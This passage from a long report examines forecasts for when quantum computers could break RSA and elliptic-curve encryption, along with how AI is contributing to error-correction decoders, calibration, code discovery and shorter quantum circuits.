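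Most of the prize money still depends on Congress, and only $2.5 million comes from the 2026 budget, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The $215 Million Quantum Race That Took Washington a Decade to Build* (2026). The department also plans to spend $45 million on a separate laboratory program to test quantum computers with benchmarks that do not favor one type of hardware.

The contest's goal is scientific utility, meaning useful results that conventional supercomputers can't produce. A machine could achieve this without meeting DARPA's requirement that it be worth its cost. It could also win a prize without meeting either standard, because classical computers can already handle some chemistry problems, such as those on iridium and platinum compounds, that would need up to about 200 logical qubits on a quantum computer.

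The choice of problems will therefore matter as much as the number of qubits. A scientific advisory committee to the department warned that a race for more physical qubits could produce impressive demonstrations with little scientific value. It recommended measuring the speed and accuracy of logical operations, how long a machine can keep running, and whether it can solve complete scientific problems, according to a Russian news report, *США ставят $215 млн на квантовый компьютер без права на ошибку* (Antipov, 2026).

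The department has since named eight scientific problems for judging the first machines, but *Quantum Genesis Priority Applications* (Ivezic, 2026) points out that it has not published benchmarks for them. A benchmark would specify the exact calculation, the accuracy required and the best classical result to beat. Until the department publishes these, companies can compare their logical qubit counts with the prize thresholds, but nobody outside the department can say in advance which result would show that a machine is scientifically useful.

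## When will useful quantum computers arrive, and why do forecasts disagree?

Published forecasts for a codebreaking quantum computer range from about 2029 to the 2050s. Expert surveys center on the late 2030s, while forecasts that extrapolate from past hardware growth center on about 2050. Both methods have weaknesses. The best-known trend forecast used a target about 18 times larger than the current one, and the main survey averages the views of 26 people who disagree widely. Forecasts for a "useful" machine tend to be earlier, but forecasters use the word for machines of very different sizes.

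### Extending past trends

In *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (2020), Sevilla and Riedel tried to base forecasts on data instead of opinion. They collected figures for 52 quantum computers reported between 2003 and 2020, and combined each machine's number of physical qubits and error rate into one index, the generalized logical qubit. The index estimates how many surface-code logical qubits a machine could support if each needed an error rate of 10^-18, and small machines score less than 1.

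Index = N / [4 × log(√10 × p / 10^-18) / log(0.01 / p) + 1]²

Here N is the number of physical qubits, p is the error rate of a two-qubit gate, and the logarithms are to base 10. If p is 0.001, the first logarithm is 15.5 and the second is 1, so the bracket equals 63. One generalized logical qubit then takes 63², or 3,969, physical qubits. If p is 0.0001, it takes 900.

The forecast itself had four steps:

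1. Sevilla and Riedel took reports of superconducting machines from 2007 to 2020 and kept only those that set a record for qubit number or error rate.
2. They fitted a straight line to each set of records on a logarithmic scale, which assumes steady exponential progress.
3. They combined the two lines into the index and found when it would pass 1, their marker for proof-of-concept fault tolerance. They did the same for 4,100, roughly the number of logical qubits that researchers then thought an attack on RSA-2048 would need.
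4. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times on random resamples of the data to see how much the dates varied.

| Milestone | 5% chance by | 50% chance by | 95% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept fault tolerance | Early 2026 | Early 2030 | Early 2033 |
| Breaking RSA-2048 | Mid-2039 | Early 2050 | Mid-2058 |

Sevilla and Riedel considered these dates optimistic because they had used only record results, assumed that error rates would keep falling exponentially, and ignored a possible trade-off between the number of qubits and their accuracy.

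The first forecast was correct by its own index. Riedel checked it in September 2024, in a comment on Aaronson's *Quantum fault-tolerance milestones dropping like atoms*. Google's new surface-code experiment scored about 0.03, near the bottom of the 0.02 to 0.3 that the model had predicted for that year. IBM's 1,121-qubit chip would score only 0.28 with an error rate of 0.1%. But the forecast looks too cautious if "proof of concept" has its ordinary meaning. Google's logical qubit outlived the best physical qubit on its chip and improved as the code grew, which many physicists would call a proof of concept.

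It is too early to judge the RSA-2048 forecast, but its target is out of date. That target, an index of 4,100, corresponds to about 16 million physical qubits at an error rate of 0.1%, while Gidney's 2025 design needs about 900,000. The forecast's median dates imply that the index doubles about every 20 months between 2030 and 2050. At that pace, a machine with one-eighteenth as many qubits would arrive about seven years sooner, around 2043.

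Forecasts also depend on which data are used. When Sevilla and Riedel used only machines from 2014 onward, their predicted dates became substantially earlier, but they had so few data points that the shift could have been noise.

### Surveying experts

The longest-running survey comes from the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organization that studies risks to the financial industry. Michele Mosca and Marco Piani of the security company evolutionQ have produced it every year since 2019. The newest edition, the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, was published in March 2026. On average, its 26 experts put the chance of a codebreaking quantum computer at 28 to 49% within 10 years and 51 to 70% within 15.

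These ranges reflect how Mosca and Piani convert answers into numbers, not how far the experts disagree. The survey asks how likely it is that, within 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years, someone will build a quantum computer that can factor a 2,048-bit number in less than 24 hours. Experts choose one of seven likelihood categories for each period. Mosca and Piani calculate one average using the bottom of each chosen category and another using the top. The table uses the 10-year answers from Mosca and Piani (2024), *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*.

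| Answer | Bottom of category | Top of category | Number of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely | 0% | 1% | 4 |
| Very unlikely | 1% | 5% | 11 |
| Unlikely | 5% | 30% | 7 |
| About 50% | 30% | 70% | 5 |
| Likely | 70% | 95% | 3 |
| Very likely | 95% | 99% | 2 |
| Extremely likely | 99% | 100% | 0 |
| Average | 19% | 34% | 32 in total |

Few of the experts gave estimates close to the averages. Nearly half put the chance below 5%, and five put it above 70%. One of the doubters said the odds within 10 years were near zero but that progress could speed up very suddenly.

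Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, the range of average estimates for the next 10 years rose from 19–34% to 28–49%. Part of the rise is because "within 10 years" now ends a year later. In the 2024 answers, each extra year between the 10-year and 15-year marks added about four points to the lower average and six to the upper one. The extra year therefore doesn't explain about five points of the rise in the lower average and nine points of the rise in the upper one. With only 26 respondents, six experts moving from "unlikely" to "about 50%" would add nine points to the upper average.

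The group of respondents also changed. PostQuantum's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026) points out that the survey had 37 respondents in 2023, 32 in 2024 and 26 in the latest round, and that none of those 26 works in China. It adds that the survey closed before Google, Oratomic and Iceberg Quantum published their lower estimates of how large a machine is required. Those experts might give higher chances today.

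Experts have also not moved steadily toward earlier dates. The surveys from 2019 to 2021 gave higher chances for the mid-2030s than later ones did. Mosca and Piani attribute the dip in 2022 and 2023 to tighter funding and paused research during the pandemic.

### Combining surveys and hardware trends

Gershteyn and Alber (2026), in *Quantum Horizon*, combined both kinds of evidence to forecast when a quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve keys that protect Bitcoin and Ethereum. They ran a simulation many times, each time choosing different values from these ranges:

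- The number of qubits in the best machine doubles every 1 to 2.5 years.
- The number of qubits needed for the attack halves every 4 to 20 years.
- Once a machine has enough qubits, engineers need another 2 to 12 years to make it work as a fault-tolerant computer.

This hardware model centers on about 2052, while the surveys center on 2038 to 2040. Gershteyn and Alber gave the two equal weight, which produced a forecast with two peaks. The overall median, 2046, falls in the dip between the peaks, so they advise using the probabilities of arrival by a given year instead. These are about one in six by 2035, 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2050.

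| Weight given to surveys | Chance by 2035 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | About 2050 |
| 50% | About 16% | About 2046 |
| 75% | 24% | About 2041 |

The estimated chance by 2035 rises linearly with the weight given to the surveys. Extending the line implies a chance of about 32% from the surveys alone and almost zero from the hardware model alone. The one-in-six figure is therefore about half of the experts' estimate, with no separate support from the hardware data. Gershteyn and Alber acknowledge that they had no principled reason to trust one method more than the other.

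The rate at which Gershteyn and Alber assume requirements will fall also looks slow. The fastest they allow is a halving every four years, but the RSA-2048 estimate halved every 16 months on average between 2019 and 2025, three times as fast. That pace may not last, since part of the gain came from accepting a longer calculation.

### Counting the doublings

Extrapolating hardware trends gives late dates for superconducting machines. Google's Willow chip has 105 qubits, and Google estimates that breaking an elliptic-curve key would take just under 500,000. Growing from 105 to 500,000 requires 12.2 doublings, which would take 12 to 31 years if each takes 1 to 2.5 years. Counting from late 2026, the machine would arrive between about 2039 and 2057.

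If the number of qubits needed also falls at the rates Gershteyn and Alber assume, the wait shortens to between 10 and 27 years. Neither range includes time to make the finished machine work.

The same calculation for neutral atoms gives a very different answer.

| Starting point | Target | Doublings | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 superconducting qubits | 500,000, to break an elliptic-curve key in about 20 minutes | 12.2 | 12 to 31 |
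| 6,100 atoms held in place | 11,961, to break an elliptic-curve key in 264 days | 1.0 | 1 to 2.4 |
| 6,100 atoms held in place | 26,000, to break an elliptic-curve key in 10 days | 2.1 | 2 to 5 |
| 6,100 atoms held in place | 102,000, to break an RSA-2048 key in 97 days | 4.1 | 4 to 10 |
| 500 atoms in fault-tolerant operations | 11,961, to break an elliptic-curve key in 264 days | 4.6 | 5 to 11 |

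The 6,100 atoms did no computing, so the second row does not mean that a codebreaking machine will arrive before 2030, as a literal reading would suggest. Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI*, report that the atoms kept their quantum states for 12.6 seconds, which makes them good for storing information. A codebreaking computer would also need accurate gates across the whole array and faster rounds of error correction, and the smallest design would have to run for months without a break.

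The number of qubits is therefore no longer the main limit for neutral-atom computers. Their timetable depends on a few engineering problems. Progress on these has not followed a regular doubling that forecasters could extrapolate, so solving them could take three years or more than fifteen.

### Company roadmaps and prediction markets

Companies publish much earlier dates. According to Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, IBM hoped to show a genuine advantage over classical computers in 2026 and to have a more powerful fault-tolerant system by 2029. Mothukuri and Parizi write that several companies now aim to have 100,000 or more physical qubits by the early 2030s. To reach 100,000 by mid-2032 from Willow's 105, a company using superconducting qubits would have to double its qubit count about every seven months. Companies with such plans are assuming they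 can break from the trend, for example by linking many identical chips.

Companies appear to have a good record of meeting their dates. Quantum Brief's *Quantum roadmap tracker* lists 50 milestones from 21 companies. Of the 29 with a result, 27 (93%) were delivered and two slipped. The other 21 are still to come.

However, many of these milestones are weak evidence of forecasting skill. Both entries for Atom Computing, a 1,180-qubit array and its selection for DARPA's Stage C, carry the date when the company announced the achievement, so neither tests a prediction. For some of the other deliveries, the only evidence is the company's own claim. The large fault-tolerant machines have not been built yet, and they are much harder to build than most of what companies have delivered.

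Even for a recent milestone, it can be hard to judge whether the goal was met. IBM announced on schedule in July 2026 that it had achieved quantum advantage, but classical computers have since matched the calculation behind that claim, so someone tracking IBM's progress could reasonably record the goal as delivered or as disputed.

Prediction markets respond to news faster than annual surveys. In January 2026, prices on the US exchange Kalshi implied a roughly 40% chance of a useful quantum computer by 2030. That figure depends on how the contract defines "useful", and it isn't a forecast of codebreaking.

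Consultants and security companies also publish dates. Forrester's *Practical Quantum Computing By 2030 Is Likely* projects both practical use and codebreaking by 2030. It cites, among other evidence, Procter & Gamble's use of combined quantum and classical methods to shorten an optimization task from hours to minutes. This example is weak support for the codebreaking date, because such hybrid methods do not need the large error-corrected machine that Shor's algorithm requires. Project Eleven, a company that helps blockchains prepare for quantum attacks, uses 2033 as its baseline.

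### Could the whole project fail?

Factoring records are a poor measure of early progress in quantum computing. The largest number properly factored with Shor's algorithm is still 15, and a popular objection is that this shows no progress. But a machine can run hardly any of Shor's algorithm until error correction works well. After that, factoring larger numbers mainly takes more logical qubits and more time. *Before we start on quantum* (Aaronson, 2026) compares the objection to dismissing the Manhattan Project in 1944 because it hadn't produced even a small nuclear explosion. This comparison favors quantum computing because the Manhattan Project succeeded, and a comparison with fusion power would be less encouraging.

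Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has argued for about two decades that large quantum computers will never work. In his view, small noisy machines are too weak computationally to produce the high-quality logical qubits that error correction needs, and errors in entangled qubits will be correlated in ways that error-correcting codes cannot fix. If he is right, engineers would find that error rates stop falling before the machines become useful.

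Recent experiments count against Kalai. On both Willow and Helios, errors fell each time the code distance increased, as error-correction theory predicts. In December 2025, Aaronson wrote in *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"* that the voice in his head asking whether Kalai might be right "can barely be heard".

Nobody has yet shown that logical error rates keep falling to the 10^-12 or lower that codebreaking needs. Google's hourly bursts are correlated errors of the general kind Kalai worries about, though they may have an ordinary cause that engineers can remove.

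In the 2024 survey, experts considered ordinary technical difficulty the most likely reason for a delay of more than 30 years. Unexpected effects of known physics, such as unavoidable correlated noise, were a distant second. Daniel Gottesman of the University of Maryland thought that technical challenges could slow progress by an unknown amount but probably wouldn't stop it. Four of the 32 experts thought there was less than a 70% chance that a codebreaking machine would be built even within 30 years.

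Kalai's argument matters much more for whether a useful quantum computer will ever exist than for whether one will arrive soon. Someone who gives a 20% chance of one by 2035, and then allows a 5% chance that building one is impossible, should lower the 20% only to 19%.

### Aaronson's warning about 2029

Aaronson spent years correcting exaggerated claims about quantum computers, so his comments in November 2025 drew attention. He called it "a live possibility" that a fault-tolerant quantum computer would run Shor's algorithm before the next US presidential election, in 2028. Investors treated this as a prediction. Aaronson then explained that factoring the number 15 would count as running the algorithm, and that he meant only that he couldn't confidently rule it out. He also said that anyone nearly certain that a quantum computer would break 2,048-bit encryption within three to five years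 was overconfident.

Aaronson's tone became more urgent in 2026. *Aaronson Warns* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in April he said hardware experts now expected a codebreaking machine by around 2029, and urged people to replace vulnerable encryption now. In December 2025 he had said that he himself still didn't know how many years it would take, but that the year's progress had made him take companies' plans for 2028 and 2029 more seriously. By then, several types of machine had achieved two-qubit gates with error rates below 0.1%.

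Other security specialists disagree about how likely a useful quantum computer is by 2029. The cryptographer Bernstein (2026) repeated his 2023 estimate of a 50% chance that a secret machine would break RSA-2048 by 2029 and a 50% chance that a public one would by 2032. The security technologist Schneier (2026) welcomed Google's plan to change its encryption by 2029 but did not expect a useful quantum computer anywhere near that year.

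### Why the forecasts differ

Some of the disagreement disappears when forecasters say what they mean by "useful". In September 2024, Aaronson wrote that if hardware kept improving at its recent rate, he saw no reason why useful fault-tolerant machines wouldn't exist within a decade. Riedel replied that this seemed too soon, since his trend gave only about three generalized logical qubits by 2034. Aaronson had in mind a machine with about 100 logical qubits and an error rate of 10^-6, which is a trillion times higher than Riedel's index allows. Riedel agreed that such a machine was probably achievable by 2034, but was surprised that it could tell anyone something interesting.

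Physicists also disagree on that last point. Aaronson thought a machine of this size could usefully simulate the Fermi-Hubbard model, a simplified description of electrons in a material. Quantum Frontiers' *What is next in quantum advantage?* judges a machine with 100 logical qubits running about 100,000 gates to be at least ten times too small for that task.

The forecasts in the table refer to several different events, so their dates are not directly comparable.

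| Forecast | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and Riedel, 2020 | Breaking RSA-2048 with superconducting qubits | Under 5% before 2039, median 2050 |
| Bernstein, 2023 | Breaking RSA-2048 with a publicly known machine | 50% by 2032 |
| Kalshi, January 2026 | A "useful" quantum computer | About 40% by 2030 |
| Mosca and Piani, March 2026 | Factoring a 2,048-bit number within 24 hours | 28 to 49% within 10 years |
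| Gershteyn and Alber, June 2026 | Breaking Bitcoin's elliptic-curve keys | 8 to 24% by 2035, about 60% by 2050 |
| DARPA, October 2026 | At least one company able to build a machine worth more than it costs | "More likely than not" by 2033 |

Even forecasts about codebreaking can be about different events. A machine built to Gidney's design would take about five days to break each RSA-2048 key, so it would fail the survey's 24-hour test, but most people would say it had broken RSA.

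Forecasters also make different assumptions about how quickly the number of qubits needed will fall. Sevilla and Riedel held it fixed, while Gershteyn and Alber let it fall slowly. Bernstein considers ignoring better algorithms a common mistake. Reducing the number of qubits needed matters as much as improving the hardware. A tenfold reduction saves 3.3 doublings in qubit count, or about 3 to 8 years.

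Trend lines reflect sudden improvements poorly. Jaques (2024), in *Landscape of Quantum Computing in 2024*, notes that IBM's chips seemed to move backward when the company switched to fewer but better qubits, and concludes that qubit counts and error rates do not fully capture progress. These measures can hide large gains. Under the surface code formula, halving the physical error rate at distance 27 cuts the logical error rate by a factor of 2^14, or about 16,000, without adding qubits.

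Gidney (2025), in *Quantum Error Correction goes FOOM*, expects the best qubits to improve drastically within a few years. He starts from a 2014 experiment in which a simple nine-qubit code preserved a classical bit for about 100 microseconds. Ten years later, Google's test of the same type of code failed only about once an hour. The bit lasted roughly 36 million times as long, equivalent to doubling every five months. The simple code protects against only one kind of error, so the storage of full quantum information will not necessarily improve as fast. But a forecast that extended the trend in qubit counts would have missed this improvement.

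Funding could speed up or slow down the work. In the 2024 survey, Klaus Mølmer of the University of Copenhagen suggested that once the world adopts post-quantum cryptography, governments will have less reason to pay for a factoring machine. Research might then shift to simulators that are poorly suited to codebreaking. Some respondents also worried that investment would fall unless early machines soon did something valuable.

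Most people who publish forecasts gain from early dates. Hardware companies need investors, evolutionQ sells protection against quantum attacks, and many of the surveyed experts are trying to build the machines. Aaronson wrote in December 2025 that the companies solving real technical problems barely overlapped with those selling a story to investors. Cryptocurrency owners have the opposite incentive, since an early date could reduce the value of their holdings. These incentives don't make any particular forecast wrong, but agreement among people who share an incentive is weaker evidence than it appears.

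Secret research adds uncertainty that public data cannot remove. Of the 22 experts who answered a question about covert research in the latest survey, a majority thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more, and 27% by more than three. Aaronson compares the situation with March 1940, when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated how much uranium a bomb would need and sent the result to the British government instead of a journal. He expects researchers to stop publishing detailed codebreaking estimates at some point, and says they may already have done so. Google partly did this when it withheld its circuits.

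### Which results should change a forecast most

A result is strong evidence for an early date if it is much more likely when progress is fast than when it is slow. As an invented example, suppose someone starts with a 16% chance of a codebreaking machine by 2035. Suppose also that an experiment has a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028 if the machine will arrive by 2035, and a 10% chance if it won't. Success should raise the forecast to 49%, and failure should lower it to about 10%. Missed milestones should therefore count as well as achieved ones.

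Several results would meet this standard.

| Result to look for | Best so far | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| A complete set of logical gates with error rates of 10^-8 or lower, decoded during the run and without discarding data | 7 × 10^-5 for Clifford gates on Helios, decoded afterward | Would bring valuable scientific calculations within reach |
| Logical errors that keep falling below 10^-10 over long runs | A floor at about 10^-10 in Google's simpler code | Would weaken Kalai's objection and support the resource estimates |
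| Accurate gates across thousands of atoms, with rounds of about a millisecond | A few hundred atoms, with rounds of several milliseconds | Would make the smallest codebreaking designs believable |
| Many superconducting chips linked with errors as low as those within a chip | Single chips with 100 to 156 high-quality qubits | Would replace slow doubling with factory production |

Many experts in the 2024 survey wanted similar evidence, especially reliable operations on logical qubits and links between separate modules. Gottesman asked for fault-tolerant circuits that clearly beat the same circuits without error correction, whichever circuits the testers choose.

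A fault-tolerant run of Shor's algorithm that factored 15 would be useful evidence too, because all the main parts of the computer would have to work together. Aaronson expects steady progress to larger numbers after that, but doesn't claim to know how fast. A new record for the number of physical qubits should change a forecast much less, unless the qubits are also accurate and running error correction. The same goes for a new roadmap or another random-sampling experiment, since both would probably appear whether codebreaking was five years away or thirty.

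Forecasts can be checked against the target dates for the Department of Energy's competition and IBM's Starling. A machine with 100 logical qubits that ran hundreds of millions of operations in 2028 would make codebreaking in the early 2030s much more plausible. If nobody has come close to that by the end of 2029, forecasters should shift probability from the early 2030s to later dates, even if qubit counts are still doubling on schedule.

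## Will AI bring quantum computers forward or take over their tasks?

AI is doing some of both. In 2026, AI agents cut the estimated computing resources needed for several quantum simulations by factors of 2.5 to 12, and learned decoders became fast enough to keep up with superconducting chips. Most of these gains would let a finished quantum computer do more, but do much less to help engineers build one sooner. AI is also improving the classical methods that quantum computers have to beat, especially in chemistry.

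### How a learned decoder works

The usual decoder for the surface code, minimum-weight matching, pairs up the checks whose results changed and picks the most likely chains of errors connecting them. It is fast but approximate, and it relies on a noise model that someone has to write in advance. A neural network can instead learn from examples which errors tend to occur together on a particular chip, and it can use the strength of each measurement signal as well as the final 0 or 1.

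Google DeepMind published a decoder of this kind, AlphaQubit, in 2024. It outperformed every other decoder on data from Google's Sycamore chip, according to *Scalable Neural Decoders for Practical Real-Time Quantum Error Correction* (2025). *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* reports a suppression factor of 2.18 for AlphaQubit and 2.04 for a strong matching decoder. By the surface code formula, that difference would cut the physical qubits needed for each logical qubit by about 16%, but the difference is only about 1.5 times its margin of error. AlphaQubit also took about 24 microseconds to decode each round, while a superconducting chip produces a new round every microsecond.

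Its successor, AlphaQubit 2, is much faster. Senior, Edlich and colleagues (2025), in *A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes*, describe how it works:

1. A simulator produces billions of error-correction runs. Because it created the errors, it knows the right answer for each run.
2. For each check in the patch, the network keeps a list of numbers that serves as a memory. It updates the list as new results arrive, usually in groups of three to six rounds.
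3. Other layers of the network combine each check's list with those of all the other checks, so that it can recognize patterns across the whole patch.
4. A final layer turns the lists into the probability that the logical qubit has flipped.
5. During training, a program compares this probability with the right answer and adjusts the network's weights.

In simulations of a distance-23 surface code, AlphaQubit 2 had a logical error rate of 7.3 × 10^-11 per round. The simulated noise was lower than on Google's current chips. The full network takes up to 100 microseconds per round, which is fast enough for ions and neutral atoms but not for superconducting qubits. A smaller version takes less than a microsecond per round up to distance 11, but results in about twice as many logical errors at that distance.

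The decoder also has to return its answer quickly. Senior and colleagues report a delay of up to 500 microseconds, which they had not yet tried to shorten. With that delay instead of the 10 microseconds Google assumed, the 20-minute attack on an elliptic-curve key would take about 17 hours.

Neural decoders on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that can be reconfigured for a specific task, have reduced this delay. *Real-time Surface-Code Error Correction Using an FPGA-based Neural-Network Decoder* (2026) reports a complete loop of 550 nanoseconds, including 124 for decoding, on a real superconducting processor with a patch of distance only 3. *Scaling classical hardware for accurate real-time quantum error correction* (Gu, November 2026) presents a neural decoder that decodes at distance 19 in under a microsecond per round on one FPGA. Its logical error rate was 240 times lower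 than that of existing real-time hardware decoders.

If each step up in code distance makes errors ten times rarer, a factor of 240 equals 2.4 steps. A less accurate decoder would need a distance of about 24 instead of 19, and about 1,150 physical qubits per logical qubit instead of 721. No superconducting computer has yet run a patch of either size, so the gain on real hardware could differ.

### Real-time decoding on Helios

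On December 2, 2026, Quantinuum announced a fault-tolerant calculation on its Helios computer in which a GPU decoded errors while the program ran. The decoder did not use machine learning. *Real-time decoding of quantum kirigami for fast computation with a high-rate code* (Potter, 2026) describes the method as belief propagation with ordered-statistics decoding. Belief propagation passes probabilities back and forth between checks and qubits until they settle on a likely set of errors. If they don't settle, ordered-statistics decoding ranks the qubits by how likely they are to be wrong and solves a set of equations for the errors. Both are fixed procedures that need no training, and the GPU only makes them faster.

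The experiment stored eight logical qubits in 30 physical ones, at distance 3. At seven points in the program, the decoder's output determined Helios's next operation, so the program could take any of 128 paths. EconoTimes' *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding for Quantum Fault Tolerance* (2026) gives a median decoding time of 1.17 milliseconds and a maximum of 34.17, within the 40 milliseconds that the corresponding part of the circuit took. In a separate test, decoding reduced the error rate per layer of operations from 10.79% to 0.719%.

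More complex operations worked less well. In the test of a Toffoli gate, a quarter of the runs failed the team's checks. The rest had a fidelity of 54.9% for the whole eight-qubit block, after final decoding that was done once the experiment had ended.

A trapped-ion computer may not need a GPU to decode simpler error-correcting codes. In *IonQ's Real-Time Decoder Runs on a Single Laptop CPU*, Ivezic (2026) reports that 12 laptop processor cores kept pace with a simulated ion machine of 408 logical qubits. According to a press release in *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Rehman, 2026), Quantinuum started developing GPU decoding in 2025 because it expects denser codes and longer programs to need far more calculation.

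In their October experiment, Lavasani and colleagues also tested two types of neural network as decoders on Helios data. Both could decode about ten times as fast as Helios produced check results. For ion machines, the main possible benefit of learned decoders is therefore accuracy, while speed is a strong reason to develop them for superconducting machines.

### Calibration and error-correcting codes

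A superconducting qubit works well only if its control pulses match its frequency, which drifts, so specialists have to measure and adjust each chip repeatedly. *Large Language Model-Assisted Superconducting Qubit Experiments* (2026) describes an AI system that carried out standard measurements of this kind, and *Vibe Calibration* (2026) describes an agent that brought a 112-qubit chip into operation. Another team has applied agents to neutral atoms in *Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor* (2026).

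Large machines will need such automation. If tuning each qubit took ten minutes, tuning 500,000 of them one after another would take more than nine years. But an agent that only matches a skilled specialist saves labor without lowering the error rate, and a machine can manage with fewer qubits only if the error rate falls.

AI can also search for better error-correcting codes. In *Large-Language-Model Discovery of Quantum LDPC Codes through Structured Concept Evolution*, Liu and Marquardt (2026) had a language model write and revise programs that generate codes, and a separate program scored the results. One score was k × d² / n, for a code that stores k logical qubits at distance d in n data qubits. This is the number of data qubits that surface codes would need to store the same logical qubits at the same distance, divided by the number in the new code. The best result at one storage density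 encoded 121 logical qubits at distance 24 in 585 data qubits, scoring 119.

The gain is smaller against other dense codes, which are the fair comparison. When Liu and Marquardt limited each check to nine qubits, their refined search found a code with 117 logical qubits in 585 data qubits, at distance 20. The shortest comparable published codes have at least 625 data qubits. Like the new code, they store one logical qubit for every five data qubits, so the new code uses a smaller block but needs just as many data qubits per logical qubit. Other families of codes still score higher at some densities.

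A high score also didn't guarantee fewer errors. In simulations, a distance-12 code from the same project outperformed the distance-24 code. But the study gives unusually direct evidence that the AI helped, because with the same number of attempts, the best language model beat every run of random changes and of simple step-by-step improvement.

### Shorter quantum programs

The largest measured gains from AI have come from shortening quantum programs. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) explains why some of these programs suit AI agents. A classical computer can't simulate a general quantum circuit much beyond 40 qubits. But many of the most resource-intensive subroutines only do arithmetic and change the signs of amplitudes, so each input string of bits produces a single output string. A classical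 computer can test such a circuit quickly on one input at a time. If a circuit fails on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing 10,240 random tests is below one in 2^128.

The public contest to improve Google's codebreaking circuit relied on this kind of test, and most of its more than 100 participants had no background in quantum computing. *ECDSA.Fail* reports that the winning score in July was more than 50% lower than Google's. However, the contest supplied one of the two curve points as ordinary numbers, while the full attack has to choose that point in superposition. A version of the circuit that meets this requirement is still about 35% better than Google's.

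Such gains can also slow down quickly. In the contest, most of the improvement came in the first two months, and later entries cut only another 16% before the organizers published their results in September.

Several teams now credit AI with part of their resource estimates. Guang and colleagues write that Claude models, under their direction, did the search and built the circuits for their split-up attack on elliptic curves, and that OpenAI models helped check the results. In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to redesign Gidney's attack on RSA-2048. Their main change was to share each table lookup among up to 24 primes instead of repeating it for every prime. Another team had independently tried sharing among up to eight, so not all of the gain depended on AI.

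| Attack on RSA-2048 | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney's design, at the size used in his estimate | 1,435 | 6.4 billion |
| AI-assisted design with the lowest product of qubits and gates | 2,433 | 0.98 billion |
| Gidney's smallest circuit | 1,323 | More than 4.5 billion |
| Smallest AI-assisted circuit | 1,306 | Not the lowest; it trades gates for qubits |

At the gate rate of Gidney's machine, 0.98 billion Toffoli gates would take about 18 hours instead of five days, a large gain for someone who wants to break many keys. But the faster design needs about 1,000 more logical qubits, and the smallest AI-assisted circuit uses only 1.3% fewer logical qubits than Gidney's smallest. The AI search therefore did little to reduce the size of the first machine that could run the attack.

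Most quantum programs for science are too large and too hard to simulate on ordinary computers to be tested on sample inputs, so Google researchers asked AI agents for mathematical proofs. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, wrote each problem as a precise specification in the proof-checking language Lean. Teams of Gemini 4 agents then had to supply a program, a statement of the computing resources it needs, and proofs that both were correct. An independent checker rejected any entry that altered the specification. The teams shared results on a wiki and discussed unfinished ideas at scheduled conferences.

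| Calculation | Best earlier cost (qubits × T gates) | Cost with AI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse sine, a common building block | More than 1.08 × 10^8 | 3.70 × 10^5 | More than 290 times |
| Energy that fusion fuel absorbs from a fast particle | 5.42 × 10^15 | 4.59 × 10^14 | 11.8 times |
| Light-driven change in a 47-atom molecule | 4.98 × 10^15 | 6.06 × 10^14 | 8.2 times |
| Lowest energy levels of cytochrome P450 | 1.09 × 10^12 | 4.37 × 10^11 | 2.5 times |

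The fusion result came mainly from a new physical idea. The number of steps in the calculation depends on the strongest interactions that the qubits could represent, including impossible ones in which many electrons sit at the same point. The agents' program moves the electrons onto a grid in ordinary space, where the Pauli exclusion principle allows at most two electrons at each point. The program uses this limit to rule out the impossible cases, which cuts the number of steps by a factor of 12.8, although each step takes 1.42 times as many gates.

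The factor of 290 is less important than it looks. It applies to one building block and compares the result with a design from 2018, and the agents found nearly all of the improvement through ordinary testing before they turned to proofs. P450 had the smallest gain, partly because Shirobokov and colleagues first updated the baseline with recent human improvements. Measured against the published figure, the reduction would have been about fivefold.

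Even the improved programs are far too demanding for early machines. The fusion calculation still needs 4,338 logical qubits and about 10^11 T gates per run, and it takes 500 runs. At 10 microseconds per gate, the improvements cut the total running time from about 150 years to 17. Shirobokov and colleagues expect early fault-tolerant processors to manage roughly a million operations, and say that running the programs on them will take further improvements of several orders of magnitude.

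### Fabrication, cooling and lasers

AI can work quickly on algorithms, codes and control software because a computer can check each attempt in seconds or hours. Testing hardware takes longer. To find out whether a new chip design works, engineers have to make the chip, cool it close to absolute zero and measure it. Teams building neutral-atom machines need lasers strong and steady enough to control thousands of atoms. AI can suggest better designs and analyze the results, but someone still has to build and test the hardware.

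Speeding up design alone therefore has a limited effect, as with simulation in product development. A company that needs five more generations of hardware, each taking 18 months, would finish in seven and a half years. If design and analysis take up six of those 18 months, making them instantaneous would shorten the project to five years.

Some tests take a minimum time that no software can shorten. To observe ten failures at a logical error rate of 10^-12 per round, a superconducting machine with one-microsecond rounds would have to run one logical qubit for about 116 days. Running 100 logical qubits in parallel would cut the test to just over a day, but those qubits would have to be built first. If each round took a millisecond, either test would take a thousand times as long.

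### How neural networks imitate quantum states

Neural networks can also do some of the work intended for quantum computers. A system of 40 spins, the tiny magnets in many models of materials, has about a trillion amplitudes, one for each arrangement of the spins. In 2017, Giuseppe Carleo and Matthias Troyer showed that a small neural network could replace a list of such amplitudes. The network takes an arrangement as input and returns its amplitude, so the computer doesn't have to store them all.

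To find a ground state, the program uses the rule that no trial state can have a lower average energy than the true ground state. It needs no training data:

1. The network starts with arbitrary weights, which define a trial state.
2. The program samples arrangements, choosing each with a probability proportional to the square of its amplitude.
3. It estimates the average energy from these samples.
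4. It adjusts the weights to lower the energy, and repeats.

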